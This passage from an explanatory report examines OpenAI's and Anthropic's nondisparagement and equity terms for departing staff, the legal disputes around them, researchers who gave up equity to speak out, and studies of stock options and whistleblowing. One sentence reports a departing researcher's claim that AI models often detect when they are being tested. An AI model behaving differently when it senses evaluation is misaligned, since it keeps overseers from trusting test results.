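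It is much less clear how much the agreement changed what people said afterwards. Barnes had signed, but wrote that fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She thought signing probably did have some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept her agreements.

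Barnes thought other pressures were stronger than the nondisparagement clause. Confidentiality agreements covered anything she had seen inside the company, so the clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. AI companies could also stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues, and many researchers wanted to remain neutral experts. This is one person's account, and people the agreement frightened were less likely to post about it. Still, her account suggests that removing the clause alone would not make former staff outspoken.

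The duty of secrecy also meant that outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had signed the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and knew of only five who had publicly reported their release. It asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. Some internet companies had done something similar by stating that they had received no secret government demands for data and deleting the statement if one arrived.

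Even people whom OpenAI had released from the ban on criticising it found it awkward to say so. One former employee realised he could now criticise the company but still could not mention the agreement, so he asked OpenAI for permission before saying anything.

The list of possible signers included people who worked on AI policy or safety testing, some of them in government. One commenter on the post argued that this mattered less than it seemed, since people in such jobs already avoid criticising companies in public and several of the jobs require them to give up their equity. Another answered that a hidden obligation matters a great deal on the rare occasion when such a person needs to speak. The second view seems right, especially since an official's advice to a minister or regulator could also count as a statement to a third party.

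### Selling shares after leaving

Former staff now worried more about being able to sell their units than about losing them. On 11 June, CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) used internal documents to describe OpenAI's rules on selling units. Two weeks later, CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that the company had changed the rules.

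| Seller | Earlier rules | Rules from June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Up to $10 million each in at least two tender offers | Same limit as former staff, but priority if holders offer more than buyers want |
| Former staff | Up to $2 million each in those offers, usually months later | Same limit as current staff, but lower priority |
| Former staff at competitors | Private deals outside the tender offer | Same as other former staff |

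Under the earlier limits, a former employee with $10 million of vested units needed five tender offers to sell what a current employee could sell in one. OpenAI had held three tender offers since mid-2021 and hoped to hold about one a year. An employee thinking of resigning therefore faced a long wait for their money, even if they signed everything OpenAI asked them to and never criticized the company.

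OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price, whatever they had signed. However, some people had been allowed to sell five times as much as others. OpenAI's exit paperwork also required sellers to comply with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI".

The company separated the groups partly to avoid delaying sales by current staff. It also argued that the law required it to give all sellers in a tender offer the same information. That information had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft, which it did not want competitors' employees to see. This is a good reason to keep those employees out of the main offer, but it does not explain the $2 million limit for everyone else who had left, because that limit protected no secrets.

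CNBC also found a clause that let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Staff had filed tax forms that valued each grant at $0, and some feared that the company could take their units for nothing. The forms are poor evidence that it could, because a claim on future profits can have no taxable value when granted and be worth millions later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0, and in June it promised not to enforce the clause.

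Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only company doing so. The revised rules removed the worst differences between current and former staff. Fortune noted before the December 2024 sale that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left to found Anthropic, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they held. Under the earlier rules they would have had to arrange private deals. The June announcement did not mention OpenAI's donation rounds, which let current staff give vested equity to charity but might exclude former staff.

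### Was the agreement legal?

No court appears to have ruled on the exit agreement. Its weakest point was probably consideration, the contract-law rule that a promise is binding only if the other side gives something in return. An employer that offers employees only what it already owes them has given nothing new. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post based on press reports of the contracts, argues that the agreement was therefore unenforceable, but cautions that California law might change the analysis.

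OpenAI could have replied that staff had never owned the units unconditionally, because the equity terms had always required them to sign a release. The dispute would then be about what that release had to include. A general release ordinarily means giving up legal claims. If a court decided that the required release did not include a lifelong ban on criticism, OpenAI had no right to insist on the ban, and anyone who offered to sign a release without it should have kept their units.

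California's Labor Code forbids employers to demand a release before paying wages already due, but whether vested units count as wages is uncertain. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that stock options were not wages. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court treated restricted stock as a form of wages but let the employer keep shares that had not vested. California also limits nondisparagement clauses in separation agreements so that people can still report unlawful acts at work. This protection would not have helped a researcher who thought a model was dangerous but knew of no broken law.

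If Delaware law applied, as it does to many American holding companies, a judge might have enforced a condition on OpenAI's units that a California court would reject. In January 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court let the finance firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors, because they had agreed to that condition in the partnership agreement.

Federal labour law gave some employees another argument. In *McLaren Macomb*, decided in February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law merely by offering 11 workers severance pay in return for broad confidentiality and nondisparagement promises. The board found that such terms discouraged workers from using their right to discuss working conditions. A federal appeals court later upheld the order against the hospital on narrower grounds. OpenAI's clause was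 at least as broad and put far more money at risk. But the law excludes supervisors, and it protects talk about pay and working conditions more clearly than warnings that a product could harm the public.

Securities law gave the critics their strongest case. Rule 21F-17, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. As Legal Dive explained, a company can break the rule without acting against anyone, because an agreement's wording alone may discourage reports. OpenAI's claim that it had never used its powers would therefore not be a defence. The SEC had fined D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, $10 million over a confidentiality agreement with no exception for whistleblowers, and Monolith Resources, a private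 energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

The rule covers securities violations, and most safety concerns don't involve one. An employee could use it if OpenAI had misled investors about a model's safety, but not simply because the model was dangerous.

### The complaint and the senators' letters

One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC in June 2024, and their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. They also objected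 to the secrecy of the agreements. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell all past and present staff of their right to report.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit process. The lawyers had anticipated this argument. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over similar wording, even though KBR had agreed to correct it and contact the staff who had signed. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint about OpenAI, and no investigation or penalty has become public since. The agency does not normally announce inquiries that end without action, so its silence is weak evidence about the complaint's merits.

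Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, also asked OpenAI on 22 July whether it would stop enforcing permanent nondisparagement agreements and give up other ways to penalise critics, such as barring them from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July that the company would not enforce the agreements except in specific cases, according to NDTV.

In a letter dated 1 August, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked for the revised agreements and for records of every request by employees to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). His staff had asked OpenAI for documents twice in July and had received none by 2 August, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024). Altman wrote on X that in May OpenAI had "voided" the nondisparagement terms for current and former employees, along with its right to cancel vested equity,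 which he said it had never used. He did not mention the exception for mutual agreements.

A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked in a letter which document would prevail if OpenAI's employee handbook conflicted with an employee's contract (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Kwon had told the senators that the handbook allowed reports to any government agency. The answer matters to anyone relying on the handbook, because the company can rewrite it at any time and it therefore offers less protection than a contract. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply to either letter. Grassley later proposed a law to protect AI whistleblowers.

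### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used secret nondisparagement agreements, though it did not tie them to vested equity. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there in mid-2024 that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed such an agreement for a cash payment.

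Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that no employee had ever risked losing vested equity for criticising the company. Anthropic had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June, two weeks after Piper's first report, because they conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed could now say that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

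McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka and Nanda both objected that the ones they knew of had clearly forbidden it. When Habryka pressed the point, McCandlish said that Anthropic was not denying it had offered confidential agreements and would keep honouring its obligations under mutual ones (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*).

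As the employment lawyer Shen (2024) observed in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, nondisparagement clauses had long been standard in American separation agreements. Refusing to sign was much cheaper at Anthropic, where departing staff would lose only a payment they had not yet received, than at OpenAI, where they had to fear for money they had already earned. Habryka thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad, and he had a point about secrecy, since outsiders could not tell who had signed at either company. But fewer people were probably involved at Anthropic, since employers mostly offer severance to people they dismiss, and one person who resigned in 2023 said that Anthropic had offered him no such agreement.

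Anthropic released Nanda from both the nondisparagement and secrecy terms when he asked. He had no equity that the company could have threatened. Looking back, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and he had not seriously considered turning down the money.

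## Employees who gave up equity to speak freely

Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before any of his shares vested. All three then publicly criticised their former employers. Kokotajlo expected to lose vested equity but kept it, Aschenbrenner turned down equity that had not vested, and Coxon forfeited a grant that he would have lost by resigning even if he had stayed silent.

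### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the statement Kokotajlo published that June. He wrote that he had hoped OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems improved, but that it "never made this pivot". He no longer trusted the company to act responsibly in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to put safety first, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed.

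Kokotajlo understood from the exit paperwork and OpenAI's messages that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to criticise the company later was worth more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign, and the company accepted his answer.

Soon after leaving, Kokotajlo wrote online that the equity was hard to value but probably made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and TIME valued it at about $2 million. On the lower figure, the family would have had roughly $300,000 left. Kokotajlo said they were doing fine and nobody should worry about them.

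OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units also covered him, and he confirmed later in May that he still had his equity. If the $1.7 million reflected the $86 billion valuation of early 2024, the same units would have been worth about $17 million, before allowing for dilution, at the price OpenAI paid for staff shares in August 2026. Keeping the equity doesn't change what his refusal shows about his motives, because he expected to lose the money at the time.

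Even after his refusal, Kokotajlo was bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI, so he could criticise the company but not reveal what he had seen there. On the podcast *Hard Fork* in June 2024, he struggled to give examples of recklessness, and one of the hosts told him that his warnings were not reaching ordinary people. Kokotajlo replied that anyone could see the dangers from public information. That may be true, but it also means that listeners mostly heard his opinion and very little of his evidence.

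Kokotajlo's most useful public disclosure was about the exit agreement. Piper's documents later confirmed it, and OpenAI changed its terms. In June he also joined 12 other current and former AI company employees in signing an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two months later, Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

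In 2025 he and his colleagues at a new nonprofit published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents outperform humans at everything by about the end of 2027. That November he said his own median estimate for AGI had moved to about 2030. His willingness to lose a fortune had shown that he meant his warnings, but it was not evidence for either date.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on the team that Sutskever and Leike led, and OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. According to thezvi's summary of his interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against theft of its models and research secrets, particularly by the Chinese government. By his account, he sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and human resources formally warned him for doing so. He said that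 when the company later dismissed him, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked a brainstorming document to outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI objected only to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which the company had already said in public. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 staff letter, though he felt pressure to do so. He agreed that the directors should go, but the letter did not ask for independent replacements.

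Aschenbrenner's equity was worth close to $1 million and had not vested, because OpenAI dismissed him just before he reached the vesting cliff. He says the company offered to let him have it if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. Signing would have given him something he did not yet own, much like ordinary severance pay, whereas Kokotajlo would only have kept units he had already earned.

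OpenAI's later promises covered only vested equity, so he seems to have lost the money for good. If his account is right, he ultimately gave up more than Kokotajlo did, although the sum probably mattered less to his family's finances than Kokotajlo's equity did to his own.

The timing made thezvi suspect that OpenAI had dismissed him before the cliff to have something to bargain with. The timing could also be chance. If dismissals were spread evenly over the first year, one in twelve would fall in the month before a one-year cliff. The suspicion also fits poorly with the rest of his story, in which the company was angry about a memo and looked for a reason to get rid of him, which would have given it a motive to act quickly regardless of the cliff.

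OpenAI had not answered his allegations when thezvi wrote. In July 2024 it told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure, that it disagreed with many of his claims, and that it had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined. Neither side has published the memo or the dismissal papers. If he had signed the nondisparagement clause, the interview would almost certainly have broken it, so the public would probably not have heard his side.

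### Jacob Coxon

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed them and promised a bill to pause AI development. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work.

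The next day he told Axios that Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any equity vested, so he had left two months too early to receive any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He was answering a common suspicion that AI companies talk about human extinction to make their products seem powerful and so raise their share price. His remark is a good answer as far as Anthropic is concerned.

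It leaves out the shares Coxon still held in OpenAI, which he told Axios about himself. A warning that hurt only Anthropic could have helped OpenAI, its main rival, and therefore Coxon. But he accused both companies, and a pause in AI development would have hurt OpenAI at least as much as Anthropic, so his remaining shares gave him a reason to keep quiet about the industry as a whole.

Coxon gave up his grant by resigning, not by speaking. A colleague with the same grant who left that week for another reason would have lost just as much. Axios did not report the size of his grant, but if it had matched that of the hypothetical new employee, $5.81 million at the offer price, and vested evenly over four years, waiting two more months to resign would have brought him about $726,000. He would have lost the other $5.1 million whether he left in September or November.

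He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what would come next. He said a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pressing on. He added that models now often detect when researchers are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust.

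This concession is evidence of his honesty, since someone inventing a grievance would be unlikely to volunteer it, but it also limits what outsiders can learn about Anthropic from his resignation. A thoughtful person outside the company could have made the same forecast about competition. His time inside gave more support to the claim that many people building AI sincerely fear it, because he had worked beside them.

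### Critics who kept their equity

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the exit agreement and kept his equity. OpenAI released him from it in May 2024, and within weeks he wrote on LessWrong that the company's use of such agreements had been "highly inappropriate". In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, he said that he had a financial interest in the company and had only recently been freed from the agreement. He thought others should also disclose such interests or, in some cases, give them up.

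Hilton also signed the open letter in June and explained why he thought it necessary. He wrote that OpenAI had published a good plan for testing its models, but that the teams carrying it out might have little recourse if the company gave them too little time. He also pointed out that employees had risked losing vested equity even before they resigned, because their joining agreements allowed this if OpenAI dismissed them for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. He credited the company with dropping the term.

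In April 2025, Hilton and Kokotajlo were among 12 former employees who asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had been advising former OpenAI staff for free, filed the request. According to Fortune, the former employees argued that OpenAI was abandoning the nonprofit purpose that had attracted them to it. Less than two weeks later, several of them signed an open letter making a similar case. OpenAI went ahead with its reorganisation that autumn. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether the former employees were right.

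Those in the group who still held equity were arguing against their own financial interest. The reorganisation would remove the cap on investors' returns and replace profit participation units with ordinary stock, which would probably make their holdings more valuable. But the expected cost to each of them was small. If the reorganisation would have raised the value of a $2 million holding by half, and the brief made it one percentage point less likely, the holder's expected loss was about $10,000.

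Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the company was overvalued, although he held about $700,000 of its equity that he could not yet sell. He argued that AI companies keep only a small part of the value their models create because rivals force them to spend so much on computing. The equity was a huge proportion of his net worth, and he admitted that he was anxious about it. His criticism was about business, not safety, but it shows that a large holding does not always stop someone from saying what could lower its price.

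These critics' cases show that speaking out did not require forfeiting equity, at least after May 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about the period before. Hilton spoke publicly about the agreement only after OpenAI had released him from it, and the 2025 brief came almost a year after the company had withdrawn its threats. Barnes had instead sold her equity in 2023. She could dispose of it only when OpenAI held a sale, because the company would not let her donate the units or give them to a colleague.

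### What a sacrifice can prove

Economists call an action a costly signal when an honest person would be willing to take it but most people who were only pretending would give up too much by doing so. Giving up equity is this kind of signal, because a researcher who only wanted to look principled could write a worried post and keep the money.

The strength of a signal depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose outsiders think half of the people who resign over safety mean what they say, while the rest want attention, revenge or a better job. Suppose also that 20 per cent of the sincere ones would give up a fortune rather than promise silence, and 2 per cent of the others would. The likelihood ratio is 10, and multiplying the original even odds by it gives odds of 10 to 1 that someone who refuses to promise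 silence is sincere. The probability of sincerity therefore rises from 50 per cent to 91 per cent.

Giving up equity raises the odds that a critic is right about the company much less than the odds that the critic is sincere. Suppose outsiders see a 20 per cent chance that the company's safety practices are dangerously weak. The evidence inside is hard to read, so a sincere researcher would conclude that the practices are weak 60 per cent of the time if they are and 40 per cent of the time if they are not. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the researcher's conclusion raises the chance from 20 per cent to only 27 per cent. A bigger sacrifice could not raise it further, because the calculation already assumes that the researcher is completely sincere.

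If the researcher had run the tests in question and would have raised a false alarm only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 6 and the chance would rise to 60 per cent. Listeners should therefore focus less on how much a critic gave up and more on what the critic could see. Aschenbrenner's story about the memo is valuable partly because it involves documents and other people, so a court or a journalist could check it. Coxon's forecast about racing would be about as persuasive if he had kept his shares, provided listeners accepted that he believed it.

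### Who can afford to refuse

People who forfeit equity are unusual, so their choices are weak evidence of what a typical colleague believes. A researcher every company wants to hire can replace $1 million quite quickly. An employee who supports relatives, or whose right to live in the country depends on the job, may be just as worried about a model and still sign to keep the equity. Relative to family wealth, Kokotajlo's refusal cost him much more than Aschenbrenner's or Coxon's cost them, and he still thought his family could manage without the money.

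Some of them were also worried before they joined. Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of AI progress in 2021, the year before OpenAI hired him. Someone who joins a company expecting the technology to be dangerous is more likely to leave thinking so, whatever happens there. Their conclusion may still be right, but it is weaker evidence against the company, since they might have reached it at a careful company too.

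Expecting AGI soon can also make money seem less important. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that wealth would be useless once machines are far more capable than humans, because people would either die or live in plenty. Others replied that they cared about their families' lives in the coming decades, or that money could pay for safety research now. If the first commenter is right about how some researchers think, refusing is a smaller sacrifice for them than it appears. But it is smaller only because they really do expect AGI, so refusing is still good evidence that they are sincere.

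### Why others stay silent

When only a handful of people speak out at a company with thousands of staff, how strongly the others' silence suggests they are content depends on how many worried employees would ever speak. Suppose 500 employees see the same evidence, and 60 per cent would become convinced of a danger if it were real and 40 per cent if it were not. If one in 50 of those convinced would speak out, outsiders should expect about six critics in the first case and four in the second. Seeing only three would be mildly reassuring. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, three critics give a likelihood ratio of 0.46, which lowers a 20 per cent chance of danger to 10 per cent.

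If only one in 500 would speak, outsiders should expect 0.6 critics when the danger is real and 0.4 when it is not. Three critics would be surprising in either case, but 2.8 times as likely if the danger were real, which raises the chance of real danger to 41 per cent. The same three critics can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on the share of people who would speak, which nobody outside the company knows. Large equity holdings probably make speaking rarer, so the silence of well-paid staff is weaker evidence that all is well. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, so critics who are friends or read the same forums should count for less.

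Fear of losing money is only one reason former employees stay silent. When asked why so few former OpenAI staff had announced their release, Hilton listed several others: they were unsure of the law, still deciding what to say, reluctant to join a controversy, or not inclined to criticise a former employer.

Some insiders disagreed with the critics. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, called the June letter a serious error because it would let safety staff reveal confidential information whenever they saw fit. He said employees had always been free to talk publicly about the risks of AGI, as long as they kept the company's secrets. If he had kept quiet, outsiders could easily have assumed he was afraid to speak.

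### Attention as a reward

Employees who speak out can also benefit from it. Coxon was almost unknown before he spoke out, and then reached more people than most politicians ever do. Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays on AGI in June 2024, shortly after his dismissal, and then started an investment fund that was managing over $1.5 billion by 2025. His wealth again depends on AI companies, though on many instead of one. Ho gave his interview a day after launching a company, which was already attracting heavy interest.

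Refusing to sign can also improve a person's reputation among people who work on AI safety. When Kokotajlo's choice became known, one LessWrong reader proposed that funders repay some of his loss to encourage others. Another argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leading position in the field. Signing might therefore have hurt the prospects of someone who wanted a career in AI safety outside the companies.

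These rewards affect the signal only if the person expected them. Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement before the public knew it existed, and wrote at the time that he was a bit scared of media attention and unsure what he wanted to say. Coxon resigned two years later, when he could see that the press was interested in such departures, although he could hardly have counted on 100 million readers. Anyone who leaves an AI company after him will know that a departure can draw that much attention, so listeners will have more reason to ask what that person hoped to gain.

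## What research shows about owning shares, judging an employer and reporting wrongdoing

Most research on whether owning shares keeps employees from reporting wrongdoing concerns accounting fraud, such as overstated profits or hidden losses. An employee who knows that the accounts are false has little left to judge, so these studies are mainly about how shares affect willingness to speak up. The best evidence on how shares affect judgment comes from experiments and from a betting market Google ran for its staff.

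### Stock options and silence

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies use stock options to keep ordinary employees quiet about false accounts. According to a summary by the lawyer Posner (2016), they began with 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. While the misreporting lasted, these companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49 per cent of their shares, compared with 1.62 per cent at a control group. The average was 2.17 per cent before the misreporting began and 1.67 per cent after it became public.

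At some of the misreporting companies, an employee went to a regulator or the press. The researchers compared these companies with the others:

| Misreporting companies | Options granted to ordinary staff during the misreporting | Options that staff held in total |
|---|---|---|
| An employee blew the whistle | 1.37% of shares | 3.47% of shares |
| No employee did | 2.44% of shares | 6.14% of shares |

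Companies where nobody spoke out had granted 78 per cent more options than companies where someone did. One of the researchers told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." Exposing wrongdoing usually lowers the share price, so employees with options have a reason to hope it stays hidden.

They also acknowledged that their evidence was "circumstantial", because they could not see why employees spoke up or kept quiet. Companies that pay heavily in options may differ from others in ways that make whistleblowing rare. For example, young technology companies rely on options, and many of them sell little to the government, so their staff would seldom qualify for the rewards American law offers for exposing fraud against the government. Bergman and Jenter found in 2007 that companies tend to grant options when staff are too optimistic about the company's value.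 Optimistic staff are probably also slower to suspect fraud. If so, their optimism would contribute to both the option grants and the silence.

In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Sloan (2016) called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. For example, few employees ever see false accounts, so a company that gave options to thousands of people to silence a handful in the finance department would pay a great deal for little benefit.

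This objection weakens the claim that managers grant options to keep employees quiet more than it weakens the claim that options have that effect. Employees with options lose money when a fraud comes out, whatever the managers' reason for granting them. Competition for researchers is enough to explain equity grants at AI companies, but the shares could still discourage someone from reporting wrongdoing.

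The sample is also limited to companies that got caught. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, notes that whistleblowers exposed only about 10 per cent of them, which would be about 66. If options silence people, the companies where they did so most effectively are missing from the data, and the true effect is larger than the measured one.

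Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies gave ordinary staff more options, they also did more to manage their earnings, by changing real business decisions rather than adjusting accounting estimates. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. It was not explained by companies being short of cash or having overvalued shares, two explanations that could also apply to the whistleblowing result. The study is about what staff and managers do, so it is only indirect evidence about what staff report, but it makes it harder to dismiss the connection between options and misconduct as a side effect of a company's finances or share price.

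### What speaking out costs, and what rewards change

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined every case of alleged fraud they could find at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. After removing weak lawsuits they had 216 cases, and they read about 800 news articles on each to work out who first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone outside the company's management and board. Employees revealed 17 per cent of these 152 cases, more than any other group, while auditors revealed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

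Employees had the best information, but using it often did them serious harm. Ten of the 27 employee whistleblowers hid their names. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. Several told reporters they would not do it again. These figures probably understate the usual harm, since people who expected to suffer most would have kept quiet and so not be in the sample.

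Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. Three whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The government pays for much of American health care, so health care workers are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

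Dyck and colleagues checked whether health care workers were more scrupulous, as people in regulated industries might be, and whether flatter organisations let them see more of what their managers did. Neither explained the gap. Health care also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, which suggests the money did not just attract false claims. The main weakness is that 27 employee cases is a small number to divide by industry.

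*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared regions rather than industries, using American appeals court decisions that made whistleblowing under the same law more profitable in some regions than in others. Where the expected reward rose, employees filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. The government usually joins cases it finds convincing, so the extra lawsuits were probably not weak.

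If payment can encourage people to report wrongdoing, the risk of losing income should discourage them. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020; journal version 2021) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. After an increase, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the added complaints were not all baseless. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor relations between managers and staff. States may raise benefits when the economy is changing in other ways, but that would not easily explain why the effect was strongest there.

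Unvested equity has the opposite effect to unemployment benefits because it makes losing a job more expensive. The hypothetical employee with 30,000 unvested shares would lose $2.49 million, whereas American unemployment benefits usually come to a few hundred dollars a week. That employee would still have $3.32 million in vested shares and $500,000 in savings, while a warehouse worker may need the benefit to pay next month's rent. The finding therefore supports the direction of the effect at AI companies but provides little evidence of its size.

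Employees also hesitate to report wrongdoing for reasons other than money. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that many do not know about regulators' programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate. An AI researcher has more reason than an accountant to doubt this, because few laws specify how safe a model must be.

### Do owners have a reason to raise problems early?

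An employee who owns shares should want to stop a problem before it grows. This is the most serious argument that equity helps safety, and it applies mainly to warnings raised inside the company.

Suppose the hypothetical employee with 70,000 shares, worth $5.81 million, notices a flaw in a model. Fixing it quietly would delay a product and lower the share price by 2 per cent, costing the employee $116,200. If the company ignored the flaw and it caused a scandal, the share price would halve and the employee would lose $2,905,000. An internal warning that the company acts on is therefore better for the employee financially if the chance that ignoring the flaw causes a scandal is above 4 per cent.

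Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 20 per cent in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. A fall of that size after a public warning would cost the employee $1,162,000, so as an investor they would prefer to go public only if they thought the chance of a scandal was above 40 per cent. When the chance is between the threshold for an internal warning and 40 per cent, equity encourages them to tell their boss but discourages them from telling anyone else. Internal warnings are valuable when managers listen, but if managers ignore them, an employee with shares has less reason to go public.

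The calculation also assumes the employee will still own the shares when the scandal breaks, so it does not apply to someone who expects to sell them in a tender offer next month.

*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, gives no support to the idea that options make people much less willing to report wrongdoing internally. The study recruited 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received stock options at work. Each read a story about a department manager, paid mainly in options, who discovers that a superior is falsifying the accounts, and then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report it through an anonymous hotline. They averaged 5.69 and a control group of 216 employees averaged 5.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

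The details of the options mattered more. Willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, when a quarter of the options would vest the next day and could be exercised at a profit. The researchers suggested that such people have something to lose and want to stop the damage quickly. But about half of the participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell if they discovered the fraud, which would be illegal insider trading. Some people may have been eager to report because they planned to sell first. For them, the vesting date would have ended the conflict of interest, and owning shares would have had no good effect.

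The experiment has other weaknesses. It is reported in an unpublished draft that the researchers were still revising, and 57 per cent of the control group had held stock options, so the two groups differed less than they should have. More important, participants said what they would do in a story. They were promised anonymity and had no money or job at risk. Most people like to think they would report fraud. The averages close to 6 out of 7 are hard to reconcile with the 17 per cent of frauds that employees actually revealed.

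Another experiment, *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), compared managers holding restricted stock, which they could not yet sell, with managers free to sell. Restricted stock made managers more likely to blow the whistle when large rewards were available, but it could make them less likely to do so when they were not. This may be because managers who cannot sell have a reason to stop a fraud before it does more harm to the company, but also a reason to fear the fall in share price when the fraud becomes public. A large reward could outweigh that fear. Employees of AI companies mostly hold restricted shares and have no such reward available.

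Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan argue that oversized whistleblower rewards can discourage staff from discussing a problem inside the company and so delay fixing it (McCombs School of Business, *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*).

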